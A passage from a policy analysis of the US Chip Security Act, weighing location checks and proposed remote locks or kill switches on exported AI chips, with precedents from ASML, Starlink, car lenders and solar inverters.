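The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a later version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a think tank. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes this version as slower than the original. Commerce would have a year to require the first checks. It would have two years to study improvements and two more to require them, if it chose to require them at all. Rehman also points out that inspections need only be "periodic", which could give a smuggler time to prepare, perhaps with replica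 servers like those in the Super Micro indictment.

In June Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan and the act's sponsor, proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). His amendment lists several kinds of check that Commerce could accept: audits of the data centre, statements by a trustworthy company that it has accounted for all its chips, timed messages, or another method that Commerce finds reliable.

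| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Study of ways to modify smuggled chips | Yes | Apparently deleted | No |
| Further measures that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The act doesn't direct Commerce to require them | Same as July 2025 |

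The kill-switch clause only stops people from reading the act as an order to require a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, overstates the clause's effect when it writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The list containing the clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, so the department might try to make a lock a condition of an export licence. The June text also tells Commerce to study any other method it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and lets it require improvements. A chipmaker would argue that the kill-switch clause limits this power, but the government could answer that the clause concerns only what Commerce has to do.

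Critics who say the bill plans a kill switch are describing the 2025 original, but the later versions could still make one easier to introduce. The June text lets Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and any system for disabling chips would need such a record. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring licences to operate advanced chips. Someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. That sounds much closer to an expiring authorisation than to a location check, but Congress would have to pass the new bill separately.

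The location checks may become law soon. In July 2026, the Senate's defence bill was going to include the act and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Senator Banks. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose approval the three bills needed, agreed on 3 December to attach them to the final defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the clause on kill switches could still change.

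### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

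Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, objected to kill switches on the company's blog. He argued that a switch built into the hardware would be a permanent flaw that users couldn't control and hackers could exploit. He also thought it would damage trust in American technology. He accepted software that lets owners find or erase their own phones, because the user controls it. He compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. American lenders have installed something very similar in perhaps two million cars, so people can study the benefits and errors that have resulted.

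Nvidia had a commercial reason to object, since it was trying to persuade Chinese customers that its chips were safe to buy. Reber could still be right about hackers, but his argument is much weaker against location checks, which don't have to give anyone the power to stop a chip.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade association, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Newsroom America's summary of the interview appears to contain at least one mistake, because it mentions the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who testified to the Senate in that role three weeks later.

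Still, Foster's account is believable, because Nvidia had already built the software. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes the company calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". At the end of November 2026, shortly before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Faisal reports that these providers will have to use Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which was previously optional. None of this shows that a lock would be as easy to add.

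### The chipmaking machines in Taiwan

The closest precedent for a lock on AI chips involves the machines that make them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machines cost around $200 million each, and the largest customer is Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Its unnamed sources said that American officials had raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch government, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut the machines down. ASML and TSMC declined to comment.

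No one has reported ASML remotely disabling a customer's machine, so this case can't show whether doing so would work in a war. An invader might cut the network before the command arrived. ASML's promise, like Väderstad's comment about its stolen machines, may deter people whether or not the lock works.

But ASML might not need a command to disable its machines. They need frequent maintenance, spare parts and software support, and Bloomberg described the shut-off as part of this servicing. In 2022 TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, told CNN that nobody could control TSMC by force, because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. His explanation is better evidence than the unnamed sources' account, though he too had a reason to discourage an invasion. If he is right, the machines would eventually stop working without servicing, even if an invader blocked the command.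 Congress seems to understand this, since one of the two other bills attached to the defence package, the MATCH Act, would make companies such as ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China.

AI chips depend much less on their seller. They need software updates to fix security flaws and to work well with new programs, but an owner can keep running old software for years. Security fixes also matter less in a data centre with no outside connection. Nvidia could make a smuggled chip less useful by refusing to repair or update it, but the chip would keep computing.

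### Would a lock deny anyone the use of the chips?

SpaceX's shut-off of Russian Starlink terminals is the best evidence that disabling can work against a state. But the terminals depend on SpaceX's network, while a smuggled chip can run without any connection to its seller. A lock triggered by remote command would probably do little to stop smuggled chips, because Chinese buyers, unlike the looters in Melitopol, would know about it in advance and keep the chips offline.

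Supporters of a lock can answer that an expiring authorisation would stop the chips even in an isolated data centre, much as pay-as-you-go solar systems can shut off without a network connection.

This answer works only for chips that have the lock from the start, not for those already in China. Supporters can fairly reply that AI companies replace their chips every few years, so the old ones will gradually matter less. A lock would therefore be a poor response to past smuggling, but it might limit how much China gains from future smuggling.

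A lock that only delays use also has some value. Russia took up to nine months to find even a partial substitute for Starlink. If a lock kept a Chinese laboratory from using a shipment of chips for nine months, it would lose part of the chips' useful life and might have to postpone a model. The looted harvesters would probably have lost less value in the same time, because farm machines stay useful for longer.

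### How often would honest owners' chips stop?

Checking before disabling is easier with AI chips than with cars. One company may own 10,000 chips, worth about $340 million at the price of Megaspeed's chips, while 10,000 financed cars have almost as many owners. It would be practical for a regulator to call the chips' owner and send an inspector before disabling any of them. USASF had little reason to do the same for each borrower's car. The inspector would also provide the separate information that a second check needs to be useful.

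Each mistake would also do more harm because AI chips have few owners. A wrong entry in USASF's records usually stranded one driver, while one about a cloud company could stop every chip it owns and the work of all its customers.

The Porsches that failed in Russia are the most relevant warning, because a chip that stopped whenever it failed a location check would also treat a lost signal as theft. Huizenga's June text handles failed checks more sensibly, since Commerce may require companies to report them but must first give the companies reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Supporters of a lock could copy that rule and stop a chip only after an investigation.

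Even a very reliable lock could disrupt a large cluster, because training an AI model can require thousands of chips to work on one job together. Suppose a job uses 10,000 chips, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of a mistaken stop. If the mistakes are independent and one missing chip halts the job, the chance of at least one halt in a day is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.095,

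or about 9.5 percent. Over 30 days it is about 95 percent. An error rate that would hardly matter to the owner of one car would halt this job every ten days on average.

The time lost when a chip is disabled depends on how the operator has prepared. Operators of large clusters save a job's progress regularly, because chips also fail for ordinary reasons. When a chip stops, they replace it with a spare and restart the job from the last save. On average, the job loses half the work done between two saves. The table is based on the assumptions that swapping in a spare and restarting takes 15 minutes, and that an operator without a spare waits two days for a new permit.

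| Preparation | Average time lost per stop | Share of the cluster's time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Progress saved every hour, spare ready | 45 minutes | 0.3% |
| Progress saved once a day, spare ready | 12 hours 15 minutes | 5% |
| Progress saved every hour, no spare | 48 hours 30 minutes | 17% |

With frequent saves and a few spare chips, occasional mistakes would therefore be a minor expense. But a two-day wait would be costly. If the chips cost $340 million and last five years, leaving them idle for two days would waste about $370,000 of the purchase price, plus whatever the delay costs the company.

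Spares help only when the mistakes are independent. If the regulator's server fails or somebody enters the wrong expiry date for a whole batch of permits, the spares may stop too. Hundreds of the Russian Porsches failed in this way within days. Saved progress would still protect the work already done, but the job couldn't restart until the regulator fixed the fault. A store of permits lasting several weeks would keep a data centre running through most failures of this kind, but it would also let a smuggled cluster run for several weeks longer.

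### Who could abuse the lock?

The attack on Texas Auto Center's customers and the flaws Bitdefender found in solar platforms give some support to Reber's warning about hackers. AI chips would be an even more attractive target, since stopping a few large data centres could interrupt services that millions of people use.

Whether hackers could disable the chips depends on the design. With a command lock, they could try to forge the message that disables a chip. With offline licensing, a chip stops when its permits run out, so hackers would have to keep new ones from arriving, and a data centre with stored permits would have time to respond. Flaws in the new firmware might be the larger danger, since every chip would have to run it.

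A shared key can protect owners under a command lock, but it may have the opposite effect with permits. If several regulators must sign the command to stop a chip, no single regulator can stop it. Petrie's proposal requires perhaps two-thirds of a group to sign each permit, which prevents a single corrupt regulator from licensing a smuggler. But if a permit needs signatures from six of nine regulators, any four can stop a chip by refusing to sign. Requiring fewer signatures would protect owners better but make it easier for a smuggler to get a permit.

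None of this protects a foreign customer if the US government controls the whole system. Some owners of Deye inverters lost power because of what was apparently a sales dispute that didn't involve them, and the White House may have ordered the speed limits on Ukraine's Starshield terminals. A foreign government that buys American chips could reasonably wonder whether a trade dispute would affect its permits.

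Supporters can answer that the United States already has a lot of power over such a buyer, because it can refuse to license the next shipment. A lock would extend that power to chips the buyer has already paid for. A treaty or contract could list the only grounds for withholding a permit and let the owner appeal to an independent body while the chips keep running. Tesla's and USASF's customers would have been much better off with such an appeal. An ally might be satisfied with a treaty or contract like this, but China would have little reason to trust it.

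### Could a state break the lock?

Smugglers found it worthwhile to use software that reset stolen iPhones, even though the phones were worth only a few hundred dollars each. An AI chip is worth tens of thousands of dollars, and a state could pay for laboratories that ordinary thieves don't have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China held 300,000 locked chips worth $34,000 each and spent $500 million on a bypass that worked on all of them. The bypass would cost less than $1,700 per chip, or about 5 percent of the chip's price.

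It might not need to tamper with the chips, since it could get permits through bribery, a stolen signing key or false claims about where the chips are. Because chips have few large owners, regular inspections would at least make the false claims harder to keep up.

The best reply is that a lock is useful even if it only makes smuggling slower and less attractive. Petrie's design, which builds the off-switch into the chip's circuits, might make unlocking chips too expensive, and even a firmware lock would leave buyers unsure whether smuggled chips would work. But nobody has tested either design against a state determined to break it. If China found a bypass that worked on many chips, Nvidia could not block it with an update, because the smuggled chips would never connect to its servers.

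So it would be a mistake to relax export controls on the assumption that smuggled chips will stop working. The Chip Security Act includes a more modest version of this bargain, under which Commerce considers whether chips with security mechanisms could be exported to more countries. If Commerce allows those exports and the mechanism later fails, there will be more chips to smuggle.

### Would buyers go elsewhere?

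Both sides in the Ukraine war looked for a replacement after losing SpaceX's service. Oslo's tests suggest that some buyers will look for alternatives even if nobody has disabled anything, because the possibility of remote access was enough to worry a bus operator.

China's questioning of Nvidia fits this pattern. The regulator acted when a lock was only a proposal in Washington, though it also had other reasons to discourage purchases, including a wish to promote Chinese chips. By December 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal, although it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the previous quarter. American export restrictions explain much of this, so nobody can say how many sales Nvidia lost because of the debate about locks. In July Beijing also condemned the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026,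 *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Customers elsewhere have fewer alternatives. The CAIS Action Fund argues that China can't yet make enough chips to meet global demand, and that without location checks the United States would have to restrict exports to any region with a lot of smuggling. A company in Malaysia might well prefer a chip with location checks to no chip, just as many borrowers accept a starter-interrupt device to get a car loan.

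This argument works better for location checks than for a lock. A check is a small burden on an honest buyer, but a lock lets a foreign government stop machines worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Buyers who accept locks while Nvidia has few rivals may switch suppliers when they can, and other governments may pay to develop those rivals. The June text lets Commerce waive the location checks if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips without such checks are on sale. A law requiring locks could include a similar waiver, but it would not remove the locks from chips already sold.
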